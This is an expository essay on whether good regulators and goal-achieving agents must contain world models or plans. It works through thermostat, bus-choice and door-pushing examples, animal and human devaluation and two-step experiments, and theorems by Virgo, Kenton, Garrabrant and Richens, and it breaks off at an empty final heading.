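Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces perfect regulation with a measure of how much simpler a regulator makes the world's output. Take a record of the output and find the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. Let Δ be the number of bits saved by having the regulator on rather than off. Let M be the number of bits by which knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world. If shorter programs are more likely to begin with, then for any particular pair of world and regulator

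P(world and regulator given the record) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. Every bit by which M falls short of Δ halves the bound. A regulator that greatly simplifies the output is therefore likely to share information with its world, and Ruffini counts any such information as a model. It need not resemble the world or be usable for forecasting. In a thermostat it might amount to little more than which way round the heater is wired.

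### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that applies to every good regulator. It concerns what an observer can attribute to the regulator, rather than what the regulator must contain. The observer chooses a good set, which contains every combination of regulator state and environment state that counts as success. For a thermostat, this might be every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. A system is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.

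Take the room that gains 2 degrees or loses 1 each hour, and the thermostat that closes its contact at 19, opens it at 21 and leaves it alone in between. Starting with the contact closed at 19 degrees, the system goes through three combinations and then repeats them:

closed at 19 → open at 21 → open at 20 → closed at 19

These three form a regulating set. To get beliefs from it, the observer lists the temperatures that go with each state of the thermostat. A closed contact goes with 19 degrees, so the observer treats the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19. An open contact goes with 20 and 21, so the observer then treats the thermostat as believing that the room is at either 20 or 21.

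These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. If the contact is open, the room is at 20 or 21 and the heater is off, so the room should be at 19 or 20 an hour later. If the thermostat then measures 19, its contact closes and the belief becomes "19". If it measures 20, the contact stays open and the belief is again "20 or 21". This last belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues let a system lose information as long as its beliefs don't rule out anything that could still be true.

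They proved that a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof is short because both descriptions use the same list of combinations. The system never leaves the list if and only if the beliefs never rule out the true state.

The result excludes some systems. The thermostat with its wiring reversed has no regulating set in this room, because the temperature eventually leaves the range from 19 to 25 wherever it starts. But a different choice of good set could make the reversed thermostat a good regulator, and Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the observer makes this choice.

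The beliefs an observer attributes to the thermostat also depend on which regulating set the observer uses. The largest regulating set for the ordinary thermostat pairs a closed contact with any temperature from 19 to 23 degrees, and an open contact with any from 20 to 25. An observer who uses this set will say that a thermostat with a closed contact believes the room is between 19 and 23 degrees, rather than exactly 19. Nothing about the thermostat makes one answer better than the other.

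The knowledge of how the room behaves also comes from the observer. If we move the same thermostat to a room that gains only 1 degree an hour, it still keeps the temperature between 19 and 21, and the observer can now credit it with a correct model of the new room, even though the thermostat hasn't changed. The planning controller, by contrast, stores a figure for how fast the room warms up, and would make wrong forecasts in the new room until someone or something corrected that figure.

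Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, so their theorem applies to it, but it has only one state and its "belief" never changes. A detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in, is at the other extreme. The thermostat has two states, so it ranks just above the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues conclude, against Conant and Ashby, that a designer needn't begin by building a model.

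### Rewiring the heater

If beliefs are this easy to attribute, we might look for a test that depends less on interpretation. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' test could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the test considers only what a system actually does.

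Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. If we now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way.

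Further experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means of achieving it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify every decision and goal under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

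To apply the test to a thermostat, we can change the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls to 19, the contact closes and the machine blows cold air. The room gets colder, so the contact stays closed and the cooling continues. A person at the switch would notice the room getting colder and turn the machine off, even if nobody had told them about the change. The thermostat registers the same fall in temperature but leaves the machine on.

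The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater worked differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent alone, but is one when combined with the process that created it. They take the same view of most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy no longer changes, so in general it isn't an agent on its own. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

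The thermostat's designer knew that heaters warm rooms, compared ways of wiring the switch and chose one that would work. This forecasting and comparison happened once, in the designer's head, before the thermostat existed. Whether we find an agent therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results also depend on which variables we include. If we leave out the real goal, for example, their test will identify something that leads to it as the goal instead.

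Adapting is also different from planning. Suppose a thermostat had an extra switch that reversed its wiring whenever the room got colder while the contact was closed. It would soon recover from the change to the heater, and so pass this version of the test without forecasting anything. The planning controller might fail, because if its stored figures still indicate that the machine adds 2 degrees an hour, it will keep forecasting a warmer room, comparing schedules and choosing to blow cold air. If we corrected that one figure, it would find a sensible plan straight away, but the test leaves unclear whether the correction would count as informing the controller or redesigning it.

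## Planning: forecasting outcomes and comparing options

On the process reading, a system counts as an expected-utility maximiser only if it acts as it does because it has forecast and ranked the outcomes of several actions. The planning controller meets this condition even when its figures are wrong.

The word "because" excludes Shah's twitching robot, whose predictor isn't connected to anything. To test whether a ranking causes a system's choices, we can change the ranking and see whether the choices change without further practice.

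### Consequentialist cognition

Yudkowsky calls this kind of process consequentialist cognition, by analogy with the moral theory that we should judge acts by their consequences. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines it as an agent doing X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y and prefers Y to the alternatives.

The article's main example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. People often predict that such an AI would try to become more intelligent. This prediction is justified only if the AI can forecast what would happen if it became more intelligent and if it didn't, expects more paperclips in the first case, ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and does whatever it expects to lead to more.

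Planners also differ in how much of the world their forecasts cover. A chess program forecasts only board positions, while a person can see that winning a game might win a tournament, and that the prize money would pay for a hired car to fetch milk from the supermarket.

Arbital uses the word "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave somewhat as if they chose actions for their results, but without explicit forecasts. A program that learns the video game Pong may just repeat the moves that won last time, without ever representing what would happen if it moved the paddle. This works as long as the game stays the same. Natural selection is also pseudoconsequentialist, because it works on actual results rather than forecasts.

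*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) similarly defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. The planning controller meets both definitions. A program that fills in a crossword by trying words until they fit also searches for a high score, but it needn't forecast anything about the world. Internal search therefore counts as planning only if the score depends on what each candidate would lead to.

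### Two buses and four stalls

Suppose a commuter can take the north bus or the south bus to lunch. The north bus goes to the harbour on 70% of days and to the market on the other 30%. The south bus goes to the market on 70% of days and to the harbour on 30%. The harbour has a fish stall and a noodle stall, and the market has a soup stall and a pie stall. The commuter's utilities are 10 for fish, 4 for noodles, 6 for soup and 2 for pie.

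A planner needs four parts to solve this:

- a model of where the buses go, how often, and what each place sells
- a list of options, which here are the two buses and then the two stalls at each place
- an evaluation, which gives each lunch its utility and weights it by its probability
- a selection step, which takes the option with the highest result

At the harbour the best choice is fish, worth 10, and at the market it is soup, worth 6. So

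EU(north) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

EU(south) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

and the commuter should take the north bus.

A planner doesn't have to rank options by expected utility. Suppose there were also a café at the station, worth 7 whatever happened. A very cautious planner might rank the options by their worst outcome and choose the café, because either bus could lead to a lunch worth 6. It would still be forecasting outcomes, ranking options and acting on the ranking. An older version of Yudkowsky's article on LessWrong includes a remark that expected-utility maximisation is only a special case of consequentialist reasoning, and that properties that follow from consequentialism alone don't require it. The process reading of "expected-utility maximiser" therefore requires both planning and a particular way of evaluating the results.

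Two much simpler systems would take the same bus. A lookup table could contain just three entries: north at the station, fish at the harbour, soup at the market. A system that learns habits could store a score for each action, based on how good lunch was afterwards. Psychologists and computer scientists call this model-free learning. After enough lunches, its scores would settle near 8.8 for north and 7.2 for south, with 10 for fish, 4 for noodles, 6 for soup and 2 for pie.

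Now a friend phones to say that the fish has gone off, which reduces its utility to 0. The best lunch at the harbour is now noodles, so

EU(north) = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6

EU(south) = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4

| System | What it stores | Bus before the call | Bus after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | one move for each place | north | north |
| Learned habit | a score for each action | north | north |
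| Tree search | routes, probabilities and utilities | north | south |

Only the tree search adapts without new experience, because the friend's news changes a number that it uses. The lookup table will never change, and the habit will change slowly. Suppose each lunch moves the scores for the actions that led to it a tenth of the way towards the lunch's value. If the north bus goes to the harbour on the next two days, its score will fall from 8.8 to 7.92 and then to 7.13, just below the south bus's 7.2. The commuter will switch buses on the third day, but will still order fish at the harbour, since fish has fallen only to 8.1 and it takes nine bad lunches to bring it below noodles.

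### Stored predictions

Some systems pass this test without searching a tree. Suppose the commuter has stored how often each bus has led to each lunch. The north bus has led to fish 70% of the time and soup 30%, and the south bus has led to fish 30% of the time and soup 70%. When the fish goes off, multiplying these figures by the new utilities gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for north and 4.2 for south, so this system also switches to the south bus straight away.

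Researchers call such a store a successor representation. *Reward Bases* explains that a system with one can work out its new values immediately after any change in rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* adds that the system can make choices that look like planning, using much the same computations as a habit.

The shortcut's weakness is that the stored figures depend on the commuter ordering as before. If noodles were worth 9, the north bus would still be better after the fish went off, at 8.1 against 6.9. But south would have the higher stored figure, because the stored figures don't include the value of noodles. They would also be wrong if the two buses swapped routes, and would stay wrong even after the commuter heard about the swap.

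An experiment can therefore separate planning from reliance on stored predictions by changing either the rewards or the route to them. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* uses a design in which people learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, in which either the rewards or the third images have swapped places. Both changes reverse which starting image is better. A planner should adapt equally well to both, while someone relying on stored predictions should adapt only to the change in rewards. Two experiments with people found evidence of this uneven pattern, so some human choices that look like planning may rely on predictions worked out earlier.

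### Rats and spoiled food

Long before these experiments, psychologists had tested rats by making a reward unappealing. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind for free. They then made half the rats averse to the food they had worked for and the other half averse to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a version in which the rats ate sugar pellets and then had an injection that made them ill.

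When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it produced nothing, so they couldn't learn from new experience that it now led to something nasty. The rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than the others. Later tests confirmed that both groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that spoiling the food should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces that food and can use the food's current value to decide whether to press. Purely habitual pressing would continue unchanged. Dickinson later recalled that some pressing continued after the food was spoiled, and that he and Adams had suspected it was habitual.

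More training seems to strengthen the habit. In a 1982 study, Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards and others 500 before spoiling the food. Only the rats that had earned 100 pressed the lever less afterwards. Colwill and Rescorla reported contrasting results later in the 1980s, so more training may not always strengthen the habit.

Researchers also disagree about what a rat has to experience before it changes its behaviour. In experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and then became ill once. They pressed less afterwards only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. Rescorla found that rats worked less for a devalued reward even without tasting it again.

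Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how close an action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half received the injection straight after a session with sugar water, and the other half six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action too.

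A planner that followed the chain of consequences to its end would have cut back on both actions at once. These rats may have had a good enough model of what led to what, but an outdated evaluation of the reward. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions far from the reward depend on how good it tasted last time, while those close to it depend partly on a separate, more reflex-like process. So passing the devaluation test is evidence that an animal represents outcomes, but not that it evaluates a whole sequence of actions afresh.

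### Looking for habits in people

Habits are harder to train in people. By 2018, only one published experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had produced them through extra training. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they were tired of it. After one day of training they pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits through long training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's result, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The group with more practice was no more likely to keep pressing the useless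 pedal.

People may also keep pressing for reasons other than habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that someone who is full may still want to win snacks to eat later, be bored, or think that collecting more rewards will make them look good. In their own experiment with 107 students, they instead spoiled an outcome by making it cost participants money. Three days of training had the same effect as one, and most participants stopped working for the bad outcome. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed data from two earlier snack experiments, they also found that apparent habits were more common among people who had not lost their desire for the snack. We therefore need to know what someone wants before we can infer that they aren't planning.

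### The two-step task

The best-known test of planning in people has the same structure as the choice of buses. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 adults chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own pair of further options 70% of the time and to the other character's pair 30% of the time. Participants then chose from the pair they reached and either won money or didn't. Each of the four final options had its own chance of paying out, which drifted between 25% and 75% over the 201 rounds, so participants had to keep learning.

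The most informative rounds are those in which an unusual transition leads to a win. Suppose that, before the fish goes off, the north bus goes to the market for once and the soup turns out to be worth 12. A habit learner raises its score for the north bus, since taking it led to a good lunch. A planner now calculates

EU(north) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6

EU(south) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 12 = 11.4

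and takes the south bus next time, because that bus is more likely to go to the market.

Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. The habit pattern appeared in 14 of the 17 people and the planning pattern in 10, and 7 showed both. Daw and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using a weighted average of habit scores and planned values. The median weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning. The model mixes both in every choice, so the 39% is not the share of rounds in which people planned.

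Participants did the task in a brain scanner. Daw and colleagues found that a signal in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain, reflected planned values as well as habit learning. Many researchers had believed it reflected only habit learning. The signal reflected planned values more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. One explanation Daw and colleagues suggest is that planning may train habits. The brain would then store the results of planning and later act on them without planning again.

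One reason to be careful with the percentages is that planning doesn't earn more money in the original task, as Kool and colleagues showed by simulation in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016). People who rarely planned may therefore have had little reason to plan.

Participants may also have misunderstood the task. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare kept the probabilities the same but used a story about magic carpets or spaceships to present the task and explain why the unusual transitions happened.

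| Version of the task | Participants | Median weight on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 0.39 |
| Repeated by Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 |
| The two stories | 45 in all | 0.76 and 0.79 |

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated agents that always planned but had a wrong model of the task. One agent wrongly believed that one of the first-stage characters was unlucky, so it halved the value of whatever followed that character. The standard analysis classified this agent as partly habitual. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they concluded that people who understand the task show little if any simple habit learning, and that sorting choices into habit and planning is too crude.

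That conclusion may be too strong. Researchers in Madrid gave the same improved instructions to 59 students and again found a mixture, even after excluding everyone who answered a question about the task incorrectly. Instructions still clearly matter. In an experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, people knew that their first choice affected what came next, but not which feature of that choice mattered. Only 9 of 21 showed any sign of planning.

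The two-step task is better at showing that people sometimes use a model than at measuring how often they do. The model may also be simple. Because the transition probabilities never change, someone could produce the planning pattern by remembering how often each character leads to each pair, as the commuter with stored predictions does.

### Keys in transparent boxes

In an experiment that Döhl published in 1970, chimpanzees chose between two keys. Each key opened the first box in a series of five locked transparent boxes, where each box held the key to the next. One series led to food and the other led to nothing. Chimpanzees learned to choose the key that led to the food.

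One way to solve this is backward chaining, which Arbital describes as starting from a desired outcome, asking what would bring it about, and repeating the question until the answer is something one can do now. The chimpanzee would start with the box containing the food, find the key that opens it, then find the key to the box containing that key, and so on until it reached one of the two keys on offer. A habit of choosing one particular key would be enough if the arrangement stayed the same, but it won't help if the experimenter keeps changing which boxes the keys open. Because the boxes are transparent, the chimpanzee doesn't have to remember the layout, but it still has to work out the consequences of its choice.

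*Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task* (Völter and Call, 2014) defines planning as deciding in advance on a sequence of actions towards a goal. In one experiment, chimpanzees had to prepare for a reward that was out of sight. All of them failed when they needed an object to exchange, but three succeeded when they needed a tool. Being able to plan in one setting evidently doesn't guarantee being able to plan in another.

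### When planning isn't worth the trouble

Requiring a maximiser to plan may seem self-defeating if planning takes effort. Schwarz argues that, at a fork in the road, sitting down to calculate always has lower expected utility than taking the better path. Schwarz also considers the reply that calculating is a way of deciding which path to take, not an alternative to taking one. We should then compare it with other ways of deciding, such as following instinct, and it will sometimes be the best.

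Schwarz doubts that this works, because we would also need a way to choose how to decide, and then a way to choose that. If this regress can stop somewhere, it could stop at the start, with the agent just going left. Whether or not this objection succeeds, the regress shows that no finite system can plan whether to plan at every level, so something else, such as a habit or a fixed rule, has to start the planning. The criterion should therefore allow a planner to contain parts that don't plan.

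The bus example shows when planning is worth the effort. Suppose a sign at the station shows each day whether the fish is off, and the effort of planning lowers the commuter's utility by 0.2 a day. On an ordinary day, the commuter takes the north bus with or without planning, so planning leaves them 0.2 worse off. On a bad day, a commuter who ignores the sign gets 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 on average, while one who plans gets 5.4 before the 0.2 is subtracted. If bad days are so rare that the habit never changes, planning every day is worthwhile when they make up more than 0.2 / 3.6 of all days, or one in 18. An agent that does well by its own utility function may therefore rarely plan. On the process reading, it would be an expected-utility maximiser only when it planned.

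### Nobody considers every option

Real planners also do not consider most of the plans available to them. With two choices at each step, there are about a thousand ten-step plans and about a billion thirty-step plans. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that searching for the best plan is hopeless in the real world, and that there is usually no best plan.

Pollock imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is worth 10 and delivering it to office 2 is worth 8. Going to office 2 and then recharging the battery might be worth 13, which makes it a better competitor to the plan of just going to office 1. Going to office 1 and then recharging is better still, at 15. The robot can keep adding useful errands to either plan, so almost any plan has a better competitor. If the robot could adopt only a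 plan with no better competitor, it might never adopt one.

An agent that compares single actions can miss the best plan. In another of Pollock's examples, a truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Taking both at once may damage the springs, but is still better than moving only one of them. Making two trips may be better still, but someone who compared one trip at a time would never choose it. Pollock therefore thinks that agents should choose between plans, but should make small ones for particular purposes and revise them as they learn more. For example, a rover on a strange planet might discover that sand of a certain colour is too soft to drive on and change its route.

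So the process criterion can require a planner to compare several options without requiring it to compare them all. A planner that meets this criterion may therefore overlook the best plan and fail to maximise the utilities it uses.

### Copying a planner with a table

Arbital claims that an AI that imitates a human planner must represent that kind of reasoning internally. A table of the planner's answers, like the table of chess moves, is a counterexample, at least when the number of situations is finite.

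Such a table soon becomes enormous. Suppose the utility of each of the four lunches can be any whole number from 0 to 10, and a sign at the station displays all four utilities. The table then needs 11 × 11 × 11 × 11 = 14,641 entries just to choose a bus. With ten lunches, it would need nearly 26 billion. The program that searches the tree can use the same instructions whatever the sign displays.

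*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this into a proof for programs that give outputs in response to inputs. However cleverly someone compresses a table, it must store something for each input and output it covers. If a table has N entries in total, counting inputs and outputs separately, and all of them are different, then

shortest possible table = N × log₂ N bits

If a program that has passed 100 tests were a lookup table, it would need 200 entries, which take at least 200 × log₂ 200, or about 1,529 bits. A shorter program can't be a table. For 1,000 tests, the limit is about 21,900 bits. The limit is lower if many inputs share an output, so the best tests have varied answers.

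This doesn't show that the program plans, or even that it will give the right answers on other inputs. A commenter objected that programs lie on a spectrum between tables and calculation, and that almost all real ones mix the two. For example, to find the square of a number's last digit, a program could calculate the last digit and then look up its square in a table of ten entries. The reply was that such a program still contains something true about the whole function, which a plain list of answers doesn't, and that the two will eventually behave differently on new inputs. The commenter agreed, but thought that for predicting a program's behaviour, which algorithm it uses matters much more than whether it is a table.

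### Garrabrant's conjecture

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematical foundations of agency, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. By agent-like architecture, Garrabrant meant roughly a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. A table copied from a planner seems to settle the question at once, but Garrabrant's conjecture allows for it. If a program behaves like an agent, then there must be agent-like architecture in at least one of three places:

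- the program itself
- the program's causal history
- the process that brought the program to our attention

The table of bus choices has a planner in its history, because someone had to work out the answers. The last condition covers a program that prints every possible table. Some of these tables behave like agents, but someone picking one out might need to plan to recognise it. A commuter who worked out the best bus years ago and now takes it without thinking also fits the conjecture, as would the habits trained by planning that Daw and colleagues suggest.

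Garrabrant didn't claim to know that the conjecture is true, or even how to state it precisely. It is hard to define its terms without making it trivial. One commenter gave the example of a *Sphex* wasp, which does the same thing every time it meets the same stimulus. We could say that the wasp's ancestors and their surroundings contained the world model, and that evolution was the search. But if anything that carries information about the world is a model, and anything that yields information about outcomes is a search, then the conjecture is true almost by definition, and we can't learn from it whether anything ever compared forecasts.

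*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) outlines a possible theorem about the program itself. The three parts to look for in the program are a world model, a module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values used to select among them.

1. Take a large class of possible programs and a large class of environments.
2. Run every program in every environment for some length of time, and measure how well it does.
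3. Discard the programs that do badly.
4. Discard the programs that are longer than a certain limit.
5. Ask how much agent-like structure the remaining programs must have as the time and the required performance increase.

The length limit excludes lookup tables, because a table needs a row for every possible history. If each step brings one of two possible observations, there are about a thousand histories after ten steps and about a quadrillion after fifty. The limit must still be loose enough to allow planners.

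The environments also have to be varied enough. If they were all mazes without loops, a program could get out by following the left-hand wall, a short rule that involves no planning. A theorem would have to show that no collection of such rules can do well across all the environments without becoming too long. When the article was written, nobody had stated the claim precisely enough to prove or disprove it, and the article leaves open whether some programs could perform perfectly with no agent-like structure.

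## Whether achieving many goals requires a world model

Researchers have already proved theorems about one of the three parts in that outline, the world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent machines could work without a world model, because the world is its own best model. A robot doesn't need to predict where the furniture is if it can look. Since then, engineers have trained many systems that handle a wide range of tasks without building a world model into them.

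Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does well enough at a large set of multi-step goals must have a world model, in the sense that we can work out how its environment behaves just by giving it goals and seeing what it does first.

### Goals of depth n

In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. At each step it chooses from at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

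The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists several of these in order, and its depth n is the length of the list. A composite goal consists of several such lists, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. Which it should try depends on how difficult the repairs are and how easy it is to find an engineer.

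The agent is a policy that takes a goal as well as a history and never chooses at random. It has a failure rate of at most δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. This condition requires only competence, so the agent's preferences don't have to satisfy any axioms.

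Theorem 1 is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. The table gives the largest possible error when δ is 0.1.

| True probability | n = 51 | n = 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Making the goals ten times as deep makes the estimate about three times as accurate. Even an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 needs a fairly good model if it maintains that rate at n = 501. The largest error for a probability of 0.5 is then 0.1. The agent's model can be much less accurate for rare events, relative to their probability. At n = 501 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for a 1% chance could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.7%.

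### Ten pushes at a door

To see how the proof works, suppose that a warehouse robot can push a heavy door, which opens 70% of the time. We don't know this figure, so we give the robot a composite goal with two options:

- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot has unlimited time to get back to the door after each push, and it can't affect how often the door opens. So the only choice that matters is its first turn, which commits it to one of the options.

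| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A robot that always takes the better option turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. Dividing 7 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any true probability from about 0.65 to 0.74. More pushes would narrow this range.

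An imperfect robot may take the worse option when the two are close. With δ = 0.1, it must still switch between k = 6 and k = 7, because 0.35 is less than 90% of 0.65 and 0.38 is less than 90% of 0.62. With δ = 0.4, it could turn right at k = 7, since 0.38 is just over 60% of 0.62. It would then switch at k = 8, and we would estimate 0.8.

Each push adds two items to the list, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. The first turn adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. Depths of 51 and 501 correspond to 25 and 250 pushes. Repeating the procedure for every transition gives a complete world model. The agent has to be competent only at the goals the procedure uses.

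A bad model would lower the robot's chance of success. Suppose the robot believes that the door opens 60% of the time. With ten pushes and k = 6, it turns left and succeeds 35% of the time, when turning right would have succeeded 65% of the time. With 1,000 pushes and k = 650, it again turns left and has less than a one in a thousand chance of success, although turning right would almost certainly have worked.

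### Looking one step ahead

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model. To act optimally, it only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the result it wants. If a robot pushes a door rather than pulling it, we can infer that pushing works at least as well, but not whether it works 90% of the time or 2%.

Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if an agent is optimal for all such immediate goals, its policy still doesn't narrow the possible values of any single transition probability. Their proof uses environments in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The result doesn't depend on exact ties, because we can make the differences between actions as small as we like without changing which action is best.

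A thermostat responds to the latest temperature and has one target, so its success is no reason to expect it to contain a model of the room. But a system that only reacts to its latest input can still have long-term goals. If such a system succeeded at every goal of depth 501, Theorem 1 would apply to it just as it does to a planner. AlphaGo's policy network doesn't meet this condition, because it has only one goal, though a distant one.

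A policy for a single goal can still contain some information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much someone who knew nothing about the environment would learn from being told which policy is optimal. For a very broad class of rewards, the answer is

number of states × log₂(number of actions) bits

If an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, learning its optimal policy gives us about 46 bits of information about it. This is because almost every such environment has exactly one optimal policy, and each of the 5²⁰ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. But the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so on average we learn only about a fortieth of a bit for each.

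### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training.

The questions were simpler than those in the proof, because each offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the door example, the robot should prefer three openings in a row (a chance of 0.34) to one failure (0.30), and one failure to four openings in a row (0.24). These two choices show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

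The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Greatest goal depth used | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals no matter how much training they had, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because they did well on average. As training improved the agents, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's chance of success was on average within 4% of the best possible.

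Increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference for any given amount of training, probably because the questions reveal what the agent expects to happen, and most of the remaining error was in those expectations.

Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices, so this was a fair test of the method. But the experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained without an explicit model would come to contain one, and for that we have to rely on the theorem.

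### Agents that know only part of the world

The theorem's condition is very demanding for deep goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that aren't optimal and whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They proved that for any δ below 1, such an agent will fail to meet the condition for some goal if goals can be deep enough. The robot with the wrong belief about the door shows how a small mistake can eventually become disastrous. So the theorem is most useful at a fixed depth, where an imperfect agent can meet the condition.

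An agent may also know some parts of its environment well and others badly. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, by checking whether the agent's answers to questions about that transition are consistent with the transition's true probability. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a near-optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can't be used to explore an unknown environment.

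They also proved that we can't recover the true probabilities just by assuming that an agent chooses well, because if it does badly, the same choices would always count as competent in some other environment. For example, the mistaken robot's left turn at k = 6 would be best if the door opened 60% of the time, so someone who assumed the robot was competent would wrongly conclude that the door opens that often.

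### Random choices and hidden states

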